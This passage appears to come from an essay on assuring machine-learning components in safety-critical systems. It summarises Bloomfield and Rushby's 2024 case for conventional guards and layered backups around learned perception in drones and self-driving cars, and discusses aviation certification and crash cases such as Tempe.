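A learned component can still do a dangerous job without such an approval if something else guarantees that its mistakes do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base their approach on this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Rushby had anticipated the approach in 1988 with the test program for cargo plans. They believe engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and put the effort into conventional guards around it.

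Their reason is that testing can establish little on its own. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. If its design and analysis have already made them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more.

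That factor of ten makes certification practical. A new airliner type may have to avoid catastrophic failures for a billion hours over the life of the whole fleet, but only for perhaps 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. Ten thousand hours of testing can support that first year, and experience from each year then supports the next. With a neural network, engineers lack the reasons for the initial 95%, so they may not be able to claim the factor of ten, though they can still claim it for a simple guard.

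For some machines, this solves the problem. A drone may be harmless as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back, whatever the AI commands. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the system's task so that a conventional guard can protect it. A driverless bus on its own track, for example, does not need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists the way a bus in traffic does.

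If every machine were like the drone, engineers could assure the guard by established methods and treat the network as an unreliable part, and there would be little need for a separate discipline of assuring AI. The new aviation rules also rely partly on established methods, since the draft of ARP6983 leaves the existing standards for aircraft systems and software unchanged and adds a layer for learning between them. But EASA does not lower the demands on a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, so developers still have to assure the network.

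### Guards that also need to see

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that a conventional guard relies on learned perception. A self-driving car keeps a "world model", a running record of the road, vehicles and people around it. The guard can reliably check whether a planned lane change would hit anything in that record. But if learned perception has missed a cyclist, the guard will approve a lane change into the cyclist.

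They compare several designs, most of which appear here in simplified form.

| Design | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, no guard | No |
| The same, with a conventional backup that has its own simple perception | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards and people can accept its interventions |
| A conventional guard that relies on the learned world model | No |
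| A guard with a second, separately learned world model | No, since the second model may be the wrong one |
| Several learned perception systems that build one world model, with a conventional guard | Weakly |
| The same, with a conventional backup as well | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |

Engineers can fully assure only designs with a conventional backup, but a backup without learned components can detect very little. In a car, the obvious backup is automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against collisions from the side at junctions. One study sorts accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead addresses only some of them. A counterargument is that the categories hardly matter in the last second, when a car can only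 brake or swerve.

Their answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. A car would have a learned driving system, a second learned system dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency backup behind both. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup, which cannot identify the object, would brake hard at the last moment. The second system would also detect an unknown obstacle, but early enough to change lanes.

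The second system should differ from the first in its design and training data, or preferably its sensors, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby make only modest claims for this diversity because, as with two separately written programs, nobody can feasibly demonstrate that the two systems fail independently, and some scenes are hard for every system. In San Francisco, for example, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set contained such a scene. In their design, the two learned systems therefore only have to make emergencies rarer, and the backup provides the final guarantee.

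They also look for better ways to combine the perception systems than the one in Uber's car at Tempe. A car could use its world model to predict what the sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished from view, the system could treat it as hidden and slow down. But a system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds will predict an empty road, and its sensors will appear to confirm the prediction, so there will be no warning.

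To make the backup less crude, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several specialised backups, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and a longer-range camera with gentler speed control for motorways. Another component would recognise the situation and choose between them. That component also needs assurance, and they say only that it might be possible to build it without AI, or with AI simple enough to trust.

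The proposal is strongest where stopping is safe and an obstacle is easy to detect, as at Tempe. It is weaker where the backup's reaction is itself dangerous, such as braking hard for a traffic cone. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards may also need learned perception, and that cars will need both their approach and research on making learned components trustworthy, but they judge that this research does not yet provide an adequate basis for an assured world model. That hardly matters for a drone in its own block of airspace, but a car in city traffic meets many hazards that no conventional backup can recognise in time.
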